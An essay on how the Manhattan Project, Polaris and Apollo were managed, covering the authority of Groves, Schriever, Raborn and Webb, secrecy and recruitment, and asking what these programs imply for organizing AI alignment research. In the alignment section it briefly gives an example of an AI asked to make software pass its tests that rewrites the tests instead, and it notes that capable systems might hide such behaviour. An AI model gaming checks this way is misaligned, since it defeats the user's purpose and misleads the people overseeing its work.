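# How the Manhattan, Polaris and Apollo programs were managed, and what that implies for AI alignment research

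## The three programs and the claim about their management

The Manhattan Project, Polaris and Apollo were American government programs of the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. The Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs, Polaris gave the Navy the first nuclear missile that a submarine could launch from under water, and Apollo landed the first astronauts on the Moon. They were crash programs, meaning large, urgent efforts in which a government spends freely to meet a technical goal by a deadline. All three reached their goals, and people with other hard problems have looked to them ever since for a method to copy.

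### Goals, dates and figures

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the physicist Leo Szilard's help, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs" and that German physicists were studying it. Roosevelt at first paid only for modest research. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) explains that no one yet knew whether a bomb was possible, or whether one could be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt tentatively approved building a bomb in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and gave final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge, under General Leslie Groves. The project had no deadline, and its pace came from the war and the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

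Polaris grew out of a missile project that the Army and the Navy began together in 1955. The Navy set up a Special Projects Office for it under Rear Admiral William Raborn. At the end of 1956 the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, let the Navy leave the joint project and build a smaller missile. The missile was meant to travel more than a thousand miles from a submerged submarine, and *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky 1972) records that many people thought this unachievable. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the Navy brought its target date forward to 1960, and it met that date.

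President John F. Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a national goal on 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. He wanted it done "before this decade is out". The job fell to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), then less than three years old, and to its administrator, James Webb.

| | Manhattan Project | Polaris | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
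| Goal | An atomic bomb | A missile with a range over 1,000 miles, launched from a submerged submarine | Land a man on the Moon and return him safely |
| Ordered by | President Roosevelt | Defense Secretary Wilson, under President Eisenhower | President Kennedy |
| Dates | 1942–46 | 1955 to first patrol in 1960 | 1961–72 |
| Deadline | None fixed; before Germany | 1960, moved forward after Sputnik | End of 1969 |
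| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | Among the costliest federal programs | About $25 billion, all included |
| Peak workforce | 130,000 | – | 300,000 to 400,000, depending on the count |
| Result | Test in July 1945; two bombs dropped on Japan that August | First patrol in November 1960 | First landing on 20 July 1969, then five more |

The Manhattan Project's final cost is fairly settled. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was roughly fifteen times as much, though it covered two more years. The workforce figure of 130,000 is the peak payroll. Because workers came and went, many more people than that worked on the project.

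Estimates of Apollo's total cost vary because people count different things. In *The Secret of Apollo*, the historian Stephen Johnson writes that the program "purportedly" cost more than $19 billion through the first landing. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973. Spending continued after the landing in July 1969, so at least one of these figures must be incomplete.

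Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, recalculated Apollo's cost from NASA's yearly budget submissions. He found that the series behind the $19.4 billion figure undercounts direct costs by nearly $1 billion and leaves out indirect costs. His own total for direct costs, which cover spacecraft, rockets, development and operations, is $20.6 billion. Adding ground facilities, salaries and overhead raises it to $25.8 billion, within 2 percent of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. The political scientist W. Henry Lambright, in *Managing America to the Moon*, uses an unitemized figure of $24 billion, which evidently also includes indirect costs. The total that includes indirect costs is the right one for a study of management, because the salaries and overhead paid for the government staff who managed the program.

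The two workforce figures also measure different groups. Johnson's 300,000 covers people who worked on Apollo for contractors and universities. Lambright's 400,000 covers the whole NASA system at its height, including government employees and people working on other programs. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history, breaks down a similar total into 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's own centers and 10,000 in universities. Either way, nine in ten or more did not work for NASA, which is a large part of why the agency cared so much about methods of control.

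The costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo were closer as shares of the economy than in dollars. The Congressional Research Service estimates that each took about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in its peak year, though Apollo took a larger share of federal spending (2.2 percent against 1 percent). Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager for most of the 1960s, writes in *Project Apollo* (2005) that the Moon program took 32 percent of all federal research and development money at its height.

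### What systems management is

The method that admirers of Apollo had in mind is called systems management. Johnson defines it as a set of organizational structures and processes "to rapidly produce a novel but dependable technological artifact within a predictable budget". He traces each of the four demands in this definition to a group that helped shape the method. Military officers wanted speed, because they had to answer an enemy's threat before it grew. Scientists wanted novelty, engineers wanted a product that worked every time, and managers wanted to know the cost in advance.

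These groups disagreed, and Johnson's account is largely about their quarrels. In the early 1950s the officers and scientists had the most influence. They favored concurrency, which means overlapping research, design, testing and production to save time instead of doing them in sequence. Missiles then began to fail, some of them more than half the time, and by 1959 Congress was asking why weapons that cost far more than predicted did not seem to work. Officers and scientists had little to offer on reliability or cost control, so engineers and managers gained influence. The engineers tested and analyzed more rigorously, and the managers introduced extensive cost accounting. The products remained expensive, but they became dependable and their costs became predictable. Congress in the 1960s accepted the high costs but would not tolerate surprises or spectacular explosions.

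The demand for dependability had a technical cause. A rocket engine shakes the whole vehicle over a wide range of frequencies, which breaks joints and electrical connections far from the engine. No specialist in engines, structures or electronics can fix that alone, so somebody has to design and check the whole vehicle, including how the parts fit together. This work is called systems engineering. A rocket also flies only once, and engineers cannot bring it back to see what went wrong, so every fault they caught on the ground saved a great deal of money. The method therefore relied heavily on planning, inspection and paperwork.

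Most of this came to Apollo from the Air Force's ballistic missile program of the 1950s. Until then the Air Force had developed aircraft in sequence, testing a prototype, correcting it and only then ordering production, and as late as 1950 a typical project office had fewer than ten members. This approach didn't work for missiles, because every test flight used up a missile and testing therefore required a production line. General Bernard Schriever, who led the effort to build intercontinental missiles, replaced it with a centralized and tightly planned one. NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, brought in the idea of program management from the military and its contractors, and General Samuel Phillips came from the Air Force's Minuteman missile program to run Apollo's program office, the central staff with authority over budget, schedule and technical decisions. Under Phillips, according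 to *The Program Management Concept*, that authority extended from design and purchasing to spare parts and training.

The three programs did not share one method. The Manhattan Project came before systems management and would have fallen far short of its standard of a predictable budget. It was a precursor, though, because the scientists who advised the Air Force in 1949 on organizing large weapons projects had it in mind, along with Germany's V-2 rocket. The Navy developed its own techniques for Polaris, the best known of which was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, which schedules work as a network of tasks with estimated durations.

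### The claim that organization explains the success

Praise for the method began before the Moon landing. In November 1968, an editorial in the journal *Science* suggested that the space program's most valuable by-product might be human rather than technological, namely better knowledge of how to plan and coordinate the many organizations that a great social undertaking needs. Johnson reports that after the landing, Congress held hearings to uncover the management methods behind NASA's success. Leonard Sayles and Margaret Chandler, two scholars at Columbia University's business school, studied the agency and concluded that its most significant contribution was getting a complex, dispersed organization to do what its leaders wanted while those leaders were still deciding how to reach their goal.

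Europeans had a stronger reason to believe it. In 1967 the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber published *The American Challenge*, a best-seller about Europe's lag behind the United States in advanced industry. He attributed the lag to "methods of organization above all", along with education and training, rather than to a lack of brainpower. Two years later events seemed to support him. On 3 July 1969 a European rocket, Europa I, failed for the fourth time in a row, less than three weeks before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. The body in charge of Europa could neither award contracts nor direct the technical work, and its member states withheld data it needed to join the stages together. Europe's governments later replaced it with an agency that borrowed extensively from NASA and its contractors.

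These sources do not all support the same conclusion. Servan-Schreiber was writing before Apollo had landed anyone, about computers and aircraft as well as rockets, and he blamed European schools and governments as well as managers. The *Science* editorial was also written before anyone could know whether NASA would succeed. Some later testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. For example, Harold Finger, who had been NASA's associate administrator for organization and management, calls an integrated management structure a clear requirement of Apollo's success in his foreword to Seamans's book. Lambright also admires the management, but he gives at least as much weight to Webb's skill in keeping presidents and Congress on his side.

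The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. Many observers in 1969 said only that management was one of the major factors in Apollo's success, which hardly anyone would dispute. The stronger version holds that organization explains the success of Apollo and the earlier programs, so anyone who adopts the same organization can expect similar results. This version is the one worth testing, because people act on it when they call for a new Manhattan Project. The programs' success has other obvious possible explanations, since each had a single goal that anyone could check, a rival to beat and a government ready to pay. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* observes that Apollo had the money it needed when it needed it, a luxury few NASA programs have enjoyed since. Sapolsky argues that PERT did as much to protect Polaris from outside interference as to manage it.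 If he is right, the programs' best-known management techniques may not explain their success.

People have wanted to apply the model to other problems for years. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted down a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" by 256 votes to 172. The Congressional Research Service had doubts about the analogy. Federal energy research had cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo ($98 billion) or the Manhattan Project ($22 billion), all in 2008 dollars. But the money had been spread thinly over several goals that sometimes conflicted, and the resulting products had to sell to private buyers, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

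### Alignment research and the two questions

Alignment research is the newest candidate for this treatment. It aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. An AI system can fail at this by following an instruction as written but defeating its purpose, as when a programmer asks it to repair some software so that it passes its tests and it rewrites the tests. Alignment researchers look for ways to train systems not to behave like this, and to detect it when they do. They worry that a more capable system could do the same thing on a larger scale and hide it better. Much of the work happens inside competing companies, and no one person is in charge of it.

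That arrangement looks very unlike Groves's or Webb's. People credit the success of the three programs to one head with real authority, concentrated talent, systems engineering and strict control of design changes. Whether alignment research lacks these features is a factual question, and some of them may exist inside individual companies even if they are missing across the field.

Whether the lack matters is harder to say, because it depends on what kind of problem alignment is. When Kennedy spoke in 1961, NASA's own studies had already shown that a landing was feasible, and Lambright describes Apollo as much more an engineering enterprise than a scientific one. The Manhattan Project started with less certainty, since its physicists could not promise that a bomb would work, but it still finished in under four years. Alignment is in one respect behind where either program began, because researchers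 do not yet agree on what would count as proof that a highly capable AI system is aligned, while anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home. Systems management developed for products that engineers could specify in advance and then test, whereas alignment researchers are still partly searching for the specification and the test. The methods that served Apollo may therefore be less useful for alignment, or may even get in the way.

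## One head with authority over money, priorities and contractors

To get much built, the head of a large government project needs control over money, scarce materials and contractors. In an ordinary department, a different office controls each of these, with its own rules and reasons to refuse or delay. In the programs that people now hold up as models, one person directed the budget, could put his orders for materials ahead of other people's, chose the contractors, and answered to very few people who could overrule him. Groves in the Manhattan Project, Raborn in Polaris and Webb in Apollo all had some version of this authority. So did Schriever in the Air Force's missile program, which belongs in the comparison because Apollo took so much of its method from there.

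### Groves and the Manhattan Project

Groves took over the bomb project on 17 September 1942. The order, quoted by his biographer Robert Norris, gave him "complete charge of the entire project". He was to draw up plans for organization, construction, operation and security, and carry them out once they were approved. He was then a colonel and the Army's deputy chief of construction. In July 1942 the construction program he helped to run had a million men at work and was spending $720 million a month. Through this work he already knew the wartime boards that allocated materials and the executives of the big building and industrial firms.

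Within two days, Groves sought a higher priority for the project's materials. The War Production Board gave each project a rating that determined whose orders suppliers filled first, and the bomb project was rated AA-3, well below the top rating of AAA. The engineering firm Stone and Webster had estimated that it could finish a construction job three months sooner with the higher rating of AA-1, according to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, an unsigned digest of Groves's memoir. Groves wrote a letter for the Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, to sign. When Nelson resisted, Groves said he would go to President Roosevelt, and Nelson signed. A history from Y-12, the government's uranium plant at Oak Ridge, calls the threat a bluff.

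*Manhattan District History*, the Army's internal account of the project, gives a more complicated picture than that history, in which Groves wins an AAA rating outright. Its volume *General Priorities Program* puts the overall rating at AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 only in July 1944. The Army kept the rating level with other war construction so that the project would not attract attention. However, the project could assign AAA to particular orders when it could justify it. It also had special standing for machine tools and could buy capital equipment without the Board's prior approval. This was arguably worth more than a high rating for everything, because Groves's staff could decide which deliveries mattered most without telling outsiders why. James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who advised the project, called the AAA rating one of the project's turning points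 in a 1965 interview (Nuclear Museum, *James B. Conant's Interview*).

No one had yet decided who could overrule Groves. On 23 September he met Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had managed the bomb research until then. They agreed that a Military Policy Committee would oversee the project. *Military Policy Committee*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports from Groves's memoir that he had wanted three members instead of seven or nine. The committee had three, one each from the Army, the Navy and the OSRD, with Bush as chair, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office.

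The committee worked quickly and mostly on its executive's advice. On 12 November, Fehner and Gosling write, it accepted the recommendations of Groves and Conant, canceled one method of enriching uranium, and moved three other ways of making bomb material to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. The OSRD's committee of scientists approved this two days later. The minutes of the Military Policy Committee (1942) for 10 December list brief decisions, including one that left Groves to arrange construction of a 4,600-unit diffusion plant, with the Kellogg company as engineer and the operator "selected later". Reports to the men above the committee were rare. When Bush wrote to the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff on 15 December, in *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), he noted that the last report had gone out in June.

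Groves ran all this with a staff of three, by Johnson's count. That count excludes the Manhattan District, the Army organization underneath him, which had a large staff of its own, and the Army officers who directed the daily work at each site. Still, few people stood between a problem and a decision. Groves also preferred to do business by word of mouth. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, he says that anything on paper became "a security hazard".

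#### Control of information

Secrecy was also a source of authority. Under compartmentalization, each person received only the information his own job required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces the policy to the National Defense Research Committee, which required it of its uranium researchers from 1940. Groves later made it a principle of management. In a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he writes that each member understood his own part in the total effort, "that, and nothing more".

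Groves defended the rule partly as a way of keeping people on their own tasks. One consequence was that hardly anyone below him could see enough of the project to argue with him about it as a whole. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial, but as one of many critical components.

Groves also kept control of the project's security service. At the start of 1944 the War Department handed its domestic counterintelligence work to the regional Army commands, which would have put the project's investigators under other officers. Groves moved the unit into the Manhattan District and brought its chief, John Lansdale, into his own Washington office.

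The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves chose to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, shows the benefit of this arrangement most clearly. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, concluded that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the party. Pash listed replacing him as one option but recommended warning him and keeping him under guard. The next month Groves ordered a clearance "without delay", whatever the files contained, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Four years later Groves told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

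He was probably right. A security office is blamed if it lets in a spy but gets no credit if the bomb is built, so it has every reason to refuse. Groves was responsible for both security and building the bomb, and could weigh one against the other. In his memoir, he calls this keeping authority and responsibility together, and says that the principle never changed even though the organization did.

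The drawback of giving Groves this much authority was that his superiors knew only what he chose to tell them. The gaseous diffusion plant depended on a porous barrier that would let uranium gas through at the right rate, and for a long time nobody could make a good enough one. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves says he saw no reason to report this trouble upward, since it was his to settle. He says it worked out but would have been "a terrible affair" had he failed, and he does not think anyone in his superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling". Norris, who calls Groves indispensable, argues that he chose the right technical path too often for it to have been luck. Norris may be right, but if the barrier work had failed, Groves's superiors would not have learned of a very expensive mistake until late in the war.

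### Schriever and the Gillette Procedures

In October 1951, an Air Force regulation split control of every major weapon project between two officers in a project office, one from the command that did research and development and one from Air Materiel Command, which handled purchasing and supply. One officer served as "team captain" during development, and the other took over after the decision to produce the weapon in quantity. But the captain had no authority over his colleague, so if they disagreed, both had to take the question to their superiors, possibly all the way to headquarters. Earlier that year, a study group led by Schriever had instead recommended a single organization with complete control of each project, enforced through its budget.

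Schriever got his chance with the intercontinental missile. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann called for a new agency, staffed by an unusually able group of scientists and engineers, to direct the whole effort. Schriever opened its office in a vacant church building near Los Angeles that August. Some of the scientists wanted a second Manhattan Project, but Johnson writes that Schriever rejected that approach because the missile was considerably more complicated than the bomb, and because nobody thought the Air Force had the technical staff to manage it.

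Schriever hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company with no factories, to do the systems engineering and supervise the other contractors, instead of following the usual practice of making one aircraft company responsible for the entire missile. Convair, which had been developing a missile called Atlas since 1946 and had expected that job, became one of the supervised contractors. The aircraft industry objected to a potential competitor with inside knowledge of its affairs, and in February 1955 the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from building hardware for any missile program on which it advised.

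Ramo-Wooldridge soon justified Schriever's choice. Its engineers, working with the Atomic Energy Commission and others, found that a blunt nose cone could weigh 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. That cut the missile's weight from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and its engines from five to three. Schriever also let the company contribute to the boards that selected contractors, which Johnson calls a serious and possibly illegal departure from the rule that only government officials could take part.

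Securing money took longer. Schriever at first kept his requests small so that nobody would examine them closely before he had a plan. The cost was too large to hide in several budgets, so he and Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official who had pushed for the missile from the start, briefed President Eisenhower in July 1955, with von Neumann's support. By September, Eisenhower had endorsed the missile as the country's top defense priority.

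Schriever then showed Gardner the 38 approvals he needed from offices across the Air Force and the Defense Department for his test facilities. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, asked for proposals to cut the delay, and Gardner and Schriever set up a study group under Hyde Gillette, a Defense Department budget official. Schriever later admitted they had filled it with people "who would come up with the right answers".

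Defense Secretary Wilson approved the group's scheme, the Gillette Procedures, on 8 November 1955. All decisions on ballistic missiles then went through a single committee in his office. Schriever submitted one development plan a year, covering budget, facilities, testing, personnel and progress, and the Secretary's office approved and funded it separately from the Air Force's regular procedures. The big Air Force commands still had to help Schriever, but they could no longer change or delay his work. Johnson judges that this was the first time an Air Force project manager fully held both technical and budget authority. However, Gardner never managed to separate the missile budget completely from the Air Force's.

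By 1958 the lead time for industrial facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43. Johnson takes this as proof that the new process was effective, and the drop is too large to dismiss. But it measures only how fast the program could get its buildings and plant, not how soon the missiles worked. The program also received top national priority in the same months as the new procedures, which would have shortened some of the waiting anyway.

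Speed soon caused problems inside the program. Schriever's people worked through temporary teams and wrote little down. Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical directives, but its staff often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings, so many design changes had no contractual record. When Air Force purchasing officers sat down to negotiate final contracts, they found that the companies' work did not match the paperwork. The cost overruns exceeded any funds available or planned. A committee reported in June 1956 that almost everyone had been more interested in finishing work fast "than in observing regulations", and it took more than six months to agree on new rules.

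When flight tests began, Atlas failed at an alarming rate. Johnson's explanation is that some of the procedures Schriever had escaped existed to keep technical, financial, legal and operational people in touch with one another. The 38 approvals were a bad way to do this, but the program still needed a way to do it and had to build one later.

### Raborn and the Special Projects Office

Sapolsky's book on Polaris treats Raborn's position in the Navy mainly as a matter of defense against rivals and critics, whereas other accounts often emphasize management technique. Every expensive program competes with others for money, and officials who don't control its budget or design want to. Raborn's office therefore needed ways to keep the freedom it had been granted.

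Michael Pryce's review of Sapolsky's book sets out the four strategies that Sapolsky identified (Pryce, 2011). Differentiation means showing that a program's product is unlike its competitors', so that nobody else can claim the same money. A missile that could hide under the sea suited this strategy, since neither the Army nor the Air Force had submarines. Co-optation means bringing outsiders who might cause trouble into the program's leadership or policy-making, where they gain a stake in it.

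Moderation means giving up short-term gains for long-term support. An office with a high priority could easily have demanded everything it could get, and made enemies who would outlast the emergency. Sapolsky defines managerial innovation as the use of techniques "that appear to indicate unique managerial competence" to win autonomy. The appearance matters because outsiders who believed that the office had a superior method had less reason to interfere. PERT, the scheduling method, partly served to protect the office in this way.

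This means that Raborn, unlike a man put in complete charge by an order, had to keep earning his authority from people who could take it away. It also makes his office harder to copy. Another agency can adopt a scheduling technique in a few months, but the technique will not protect the agency if its product resembles everyone else's or if its critics have no reason to trust it.

In Pryce's summary, Sapolsky credits much of the success to factors other than politics, including a widely felt strategic need for the missile, the real competence of Raborn's office, and a cautious technical strategy that avoided any fundamental advance in the state of the art. Sapolsky chose to study a government program that worked, so his account cannot show how many failed programs tried the same four strategies. It does show that Raborn's office put effort into its own independence as well as into the missile,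 and that outsiders can have trouble telling the two kinds of effort apart.

### Webb and the coalition behind Apollo

James Webb ran NASA, a public agency, in peacetime and had to ask Congress for money every year. He had a background in law and administration and had been President Truman's budget director. Before Kennedy's speech in 1961, he warned Vice President Lyndon Johnson that a Moon landing would need political support throughout the decade. Lambright writes that Webb regarded the decision to go to the Moon as the start of a short honeymoon and did not speak, as some people did, of a national commitment.

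Webb used his authority quickly. Before the end of 1961, NASA had awarded the main contracts for the rocket stages, the spacecraft and the guidance system. It had also decided to put its new spacecraft center near Houston, the home of Representative Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. Lambright thinks NASA could justify these decisions on technical grounds, but they also gave members of Congress in several regions a reason to defend the program. Grants and fellowships gave universities a similar reason. Many scientists thought the Moon program was taking talent from more useful work, so Webb paid to train more scientists and engineers.

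Webb shared the work at the top of NASA with his deputy, Hugh Dryden, a physicist who had led NASA's predecessor agency, and the general manager, Robert Seamans, an engineer. Webb dominated and dealt with the President and Congress, but he brought both men into the most important decisions, and the three presented those decisions together. This gave Webb, who was not an engineer, credibility inside a technical organization, and it gave Seamans more authority when he instructed the rest of NASA.

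Two disputes tested the arrangement. The first was over how to reach the Moon, which NASA had not decided when Kennedy announced the goal. One plan was to fly there directly, but the enormous new rocket this required would take too long to develop. A second was to assemble the mission in Earth orbit. The third, lunar orbit rendezvous, would keep the main craft in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back to dock with it. Webb let his engineers debate the choice because he thought it was the most critical technical decision in Apollo and wanted the agency united behind the result. They chose lunar orbit rendezvous, which saved the most weight over the whole mission without adding much cost.

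Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected, largely because the two craft would have to find each other a quarter of a million miles from any help. Webb argued that NASA had to prevail on a technical question of this importance. The disagreement went to Kennedy, who backed Webb.

The other dispute was about money and came from inside NASA. In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, an executive recruited to run NASA's human spaceflight office, decided that Apollo was falling behind schedule and asked Webb to seek extra funds from Congress during the year. Webb refused. Members of Congress knew little about spaceflight and had to trust NASA's figures, so a request for more money soon after the budget would suggest that the figures had been wrong. Holmes then asked Webb to move money from less important NASA programs, and Webb refused that too. Holmes took his case to the press and the quarrel reached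 Kennedy, who again supported Webb, and Holmes soon left.

So the man in direct charge of the Moon program could not get money moved into it from the rest of NASA. Webb controlled the budget, and he had to protect the whole agency's standing with Congress. Groves had no such conflict, because he ran only the bomb project. Webb also had to compromise with the Defense Department. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sought control of Gemini, the two-man spacecraft program that prepared for Apollo, Webb kept it but agreed to carry military experiments.

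Kennedy's support was essential but not perfectly reliable. In 1963 he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate in space instead of competing, and NASA's critics in Congress used this to push for budget cuts. Webb and Thomas defended the budget, and NASA still received more than the year before, but much less than it had asked for. After Kennedy's death, Webb needed Lyndon Johnson's support, and he kept it by presenting the space program as part of Johnson's plans for education and economic development.

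#### Headquarters and the centers

Webb believed that a management system needed both a hierarchy and checks and balances. Because most of the work went to outside companies, he kept NASA's own centers technically strong enough to deal with them. He gave the human spaceflight office in Washington its own support contractors so that it could stand up to both the centers and the hardware companies. He also sent personal consultants, whom he called scouts, throughout the system to bring him early news of problems. In Groves's organization, by contrast, few people besides Groves had a view of the whole program.

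The centers were hard to direct. Their engineers, many from the old aeronautics laboratories or from Wernher von Braun's rocket team, liked to do research and build hardware themselves, and headquarters had to prod them into managing contracts. The systems engineers in Washington came mostly from industry and the Air Force and were used to contracting the work out. The two groups clashed over the first flight of the Saturn V. Von Braun's team wanted to test the rocket one stage at a time, but George Mueller, who had replaced Holmes, decided to fly all the stages together, and Webb backed him.

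Subordinates also influenced decisions at the top. In 1968, before Apollo 7 had made the program's first crewed flight, George Low, who managed the spacecraft in Houston, saw that the lander would not be ready for its planned test on Apollo 8. He proposed sending Apollo 8 around the Moon instead. The directors of the Houston center and of von Braun's center agreed, and so did Webb's deputy. Webb, who was abroad, was at first inclined to refuse when he heard the proposal by telephone, but he changed his mind, and the flight went ahead in December.

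Webb's checks failed badly once, in January 1967, when a fire in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad killed three astronauts. A support contractor had warned Joseph Shea, the spacecraft manager in Houston, about the danger of fire, but he had not acted on the warning. The inquiry blamed NASA and the spacecraft's builder, North American, for careless engineering. It then emerged that General Phillips, the head of Apollo's program office, had sharply criticized North American's work in a 1965 report.

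Webb had never heard of it. The message had softened at each step as it passed from Phillips to Mueller, Seamans and then Webb. Mueller believed that he had dealt with the problem and did not want interference from above. Since Dryden's death in 1965, Seamans had been doing both Dryden's job and his own, and he and Webb, the two left at the top, were overworked.

Webb responded by taking control himself. He replaced Shea with Low, put Harold Finger alongside Seamans at the top of the agency, made North American change its space manager, and hired Boeing to supervise how that company's work fitted with everyone else's. He also told Congress as little as he could, because he thought that NASA should run Apollo and that some members wanted to take over. Enough of his supporters stood by him for the program to continue, but he had lost much of his credibility. Webb, who had done the most to hold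 the coalition together, resigned in October 1968, before the landing, partly so that the next president would find it easier to adopt Apollo as his own.

### What the four had in common

None of these men could have created his authority from inside his own project. Groves could threaten Nelson because Roosevelt wanted the bomb. In his early years Schriever had an organization, contractors and a mission, but he could not build a test site without asking dozens of people, and he needed Eisenhower's support to get rid of his 38 approvals. Webb needed Kennedy to settle his quarrels with Wiesner and Holmes, and Raborn was helped by a widespread belief that Polaris was strategically necessary. Appointing a director was easier than securing this kind of support, so a proposal to put one person in charge of another field has to say who the patron would be and how long that person's interest would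 last.

Outside wartime, a patron's backing was also never enough for long. Raborn used his four strategies and PERT to protect Polaris. Schriever popularized the word "concurrency," and Johnson says it helped explain and justify Schriever's methods to higher authorities. Webb called NASA the best-managed agency in Washington, with evident sincerity, and invited management scholars to come and look. In all three of these programs, a reputation for good management gave the managers freedom from interference. So some of the contemporary praise for these methods came from the managers' own campaigns to build that reputation, and it is weaker evidence for the methods than it seems. Secrecy protected Groves from interference, and he ran no such campaign during the war.

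Within those limits, the authority worked as its defenders claim. One person could decide whether a scientist's value justified a security risk, or whether a lower budget justified a later date, without waiting for offices responsible for only one side of the decision. This authority was least complete in Apollo, where Holmes could not make the trade-off he wanted, but Apollo still met its deadline.

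The common weakness was that bad news did not reliably travel upward. Groves kept the barrier trouble to himself, and Schriever's officers did not know what their contractors had agreed to build. Webb is the only one of the three known to have set up separate channels to catch such problems, but even he did not learn of the Phillips report until after three men had died.

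## Gathering the technical talent

The heads of these programs could choose contractors and move money, but they depended on other people for the physics and engineering. Most of the people they needed already worked for universities, companies or other military projects. A program could bring them together in one place or direct them from a distance. All three programs did both, in very different proportions.

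### Recruiting for Los Alamos

In mid-1942 the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was responsible for the physics of the bomb. It was busy with the production of plutonium, a man-made element that can fuel a bomb, and left most of the weapon research to subcontractors. Oppenheimer became director of the weapon research in June and ran it from the University of California with a few theorists, while experimenters at nine institutions from Stanford to Cornell measured nuclear properties. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of Los Alamos, reports that the lack of a common site seriously hampered even these basic measurements. By October the project's leaders had concluded that nobody could design the weapon itself this way.

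The new laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 on the site of a ranch school in New Mexico, about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe. Oppenheimer couldn't simply hire the best people in the country, because nearly all were already doing war work. He started with the groups that had been working for him under the subcontracts, which came as whole groups and brought their equipment. Robert Wilson's group from Princeton went first to Harvard, where they learned to run the university's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and then took it apart and shipped it west. A group from Wisconsin brought two more accelerators. Without this equipment the experiments would have started much later. Conant, who also chaired the National Defense Research Committee, helped get other scientists released from their war jobs.

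Most of the scientists were nuclear physicists who had little experience with how fluids and shock waves behave, which matters a great deal inside an exploding bomb. Britain sent about twenty scientists, five of them experts on explosives. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor came as a consultant and supplied much of the missing knowledge.

Senior scientists were easier to recruit than junior ones. *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, a chapter of the government's 1945 report on the project, describes a "galaxy of scientific stars" at the laboratory by the end of 1944, but adds that younger scientists and technicians did not always know enough about the goal to put up with conditions at the site. Security rules also kept the laboratory from sending recruiters to universities. The Army helped by assigning drafted soldiers with technical training, 29 percent of whom had college degrees in May 1945.

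Pay caused trouble for a year. The laboratory hired technicians at market rates, and some of them earned more than young scientists with degrees. Its personnel director proposed a new pay scale in June 1943, but the Army and the University of California, which ran the laboratory under contract, did not approve it until February 1944. Until then the laboratory could not promote anyone. The Army officer who could veto raises worked in Los Angeles and knew of the laboratory's problems only in general terms. Groves could get a plant approved in days, but not every decision below him was made that quickly.

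Oppenheimer and his colleagues had planned for about a hundred scientists, but the working population doubled about every nine months. At that rate, the laboratory would have been roughly eight times its opening size by the test of July 1945. Construction never caught up, so the laboratory twice had to lodge staff elsewhere, and the housing shortage held back hiring until the end of the war.

### Open discussion behind a fence

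Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already worked under compartmentalization on other war projects, and they vigorously opposed it for practical reasons. Designing the bomb required physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems together, and many of those problems would appear only once the work was well under way, so nobody could decide in advance who needed to know what.

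The Army and the scientists settled on free discussion inside the laboratory and unusually severe restrictions on contact with the outside. Staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on business or in an emergency. After a rumor spread that someone was secretly opening letters, many of the staff asked for official censorship, and they got it. In return the Army made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, so that no officer could control what the scientists told one another. The Army had expected to make the laboratory a military organization later, when the dangerous work of assembling bombs began, and to offer the civilians commissions as officers. It dropped the plan because the civilian arrangement worked.

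Free discussion centered on a weekly colloquium, open to anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Regular attendees would have had a fairly complete picture of the bomb. Speakers often left out exact quantities and matters of more military than scientific interest. The meetings were still the laboratory's greatest security hazard, but Oppenheimer kept them going.

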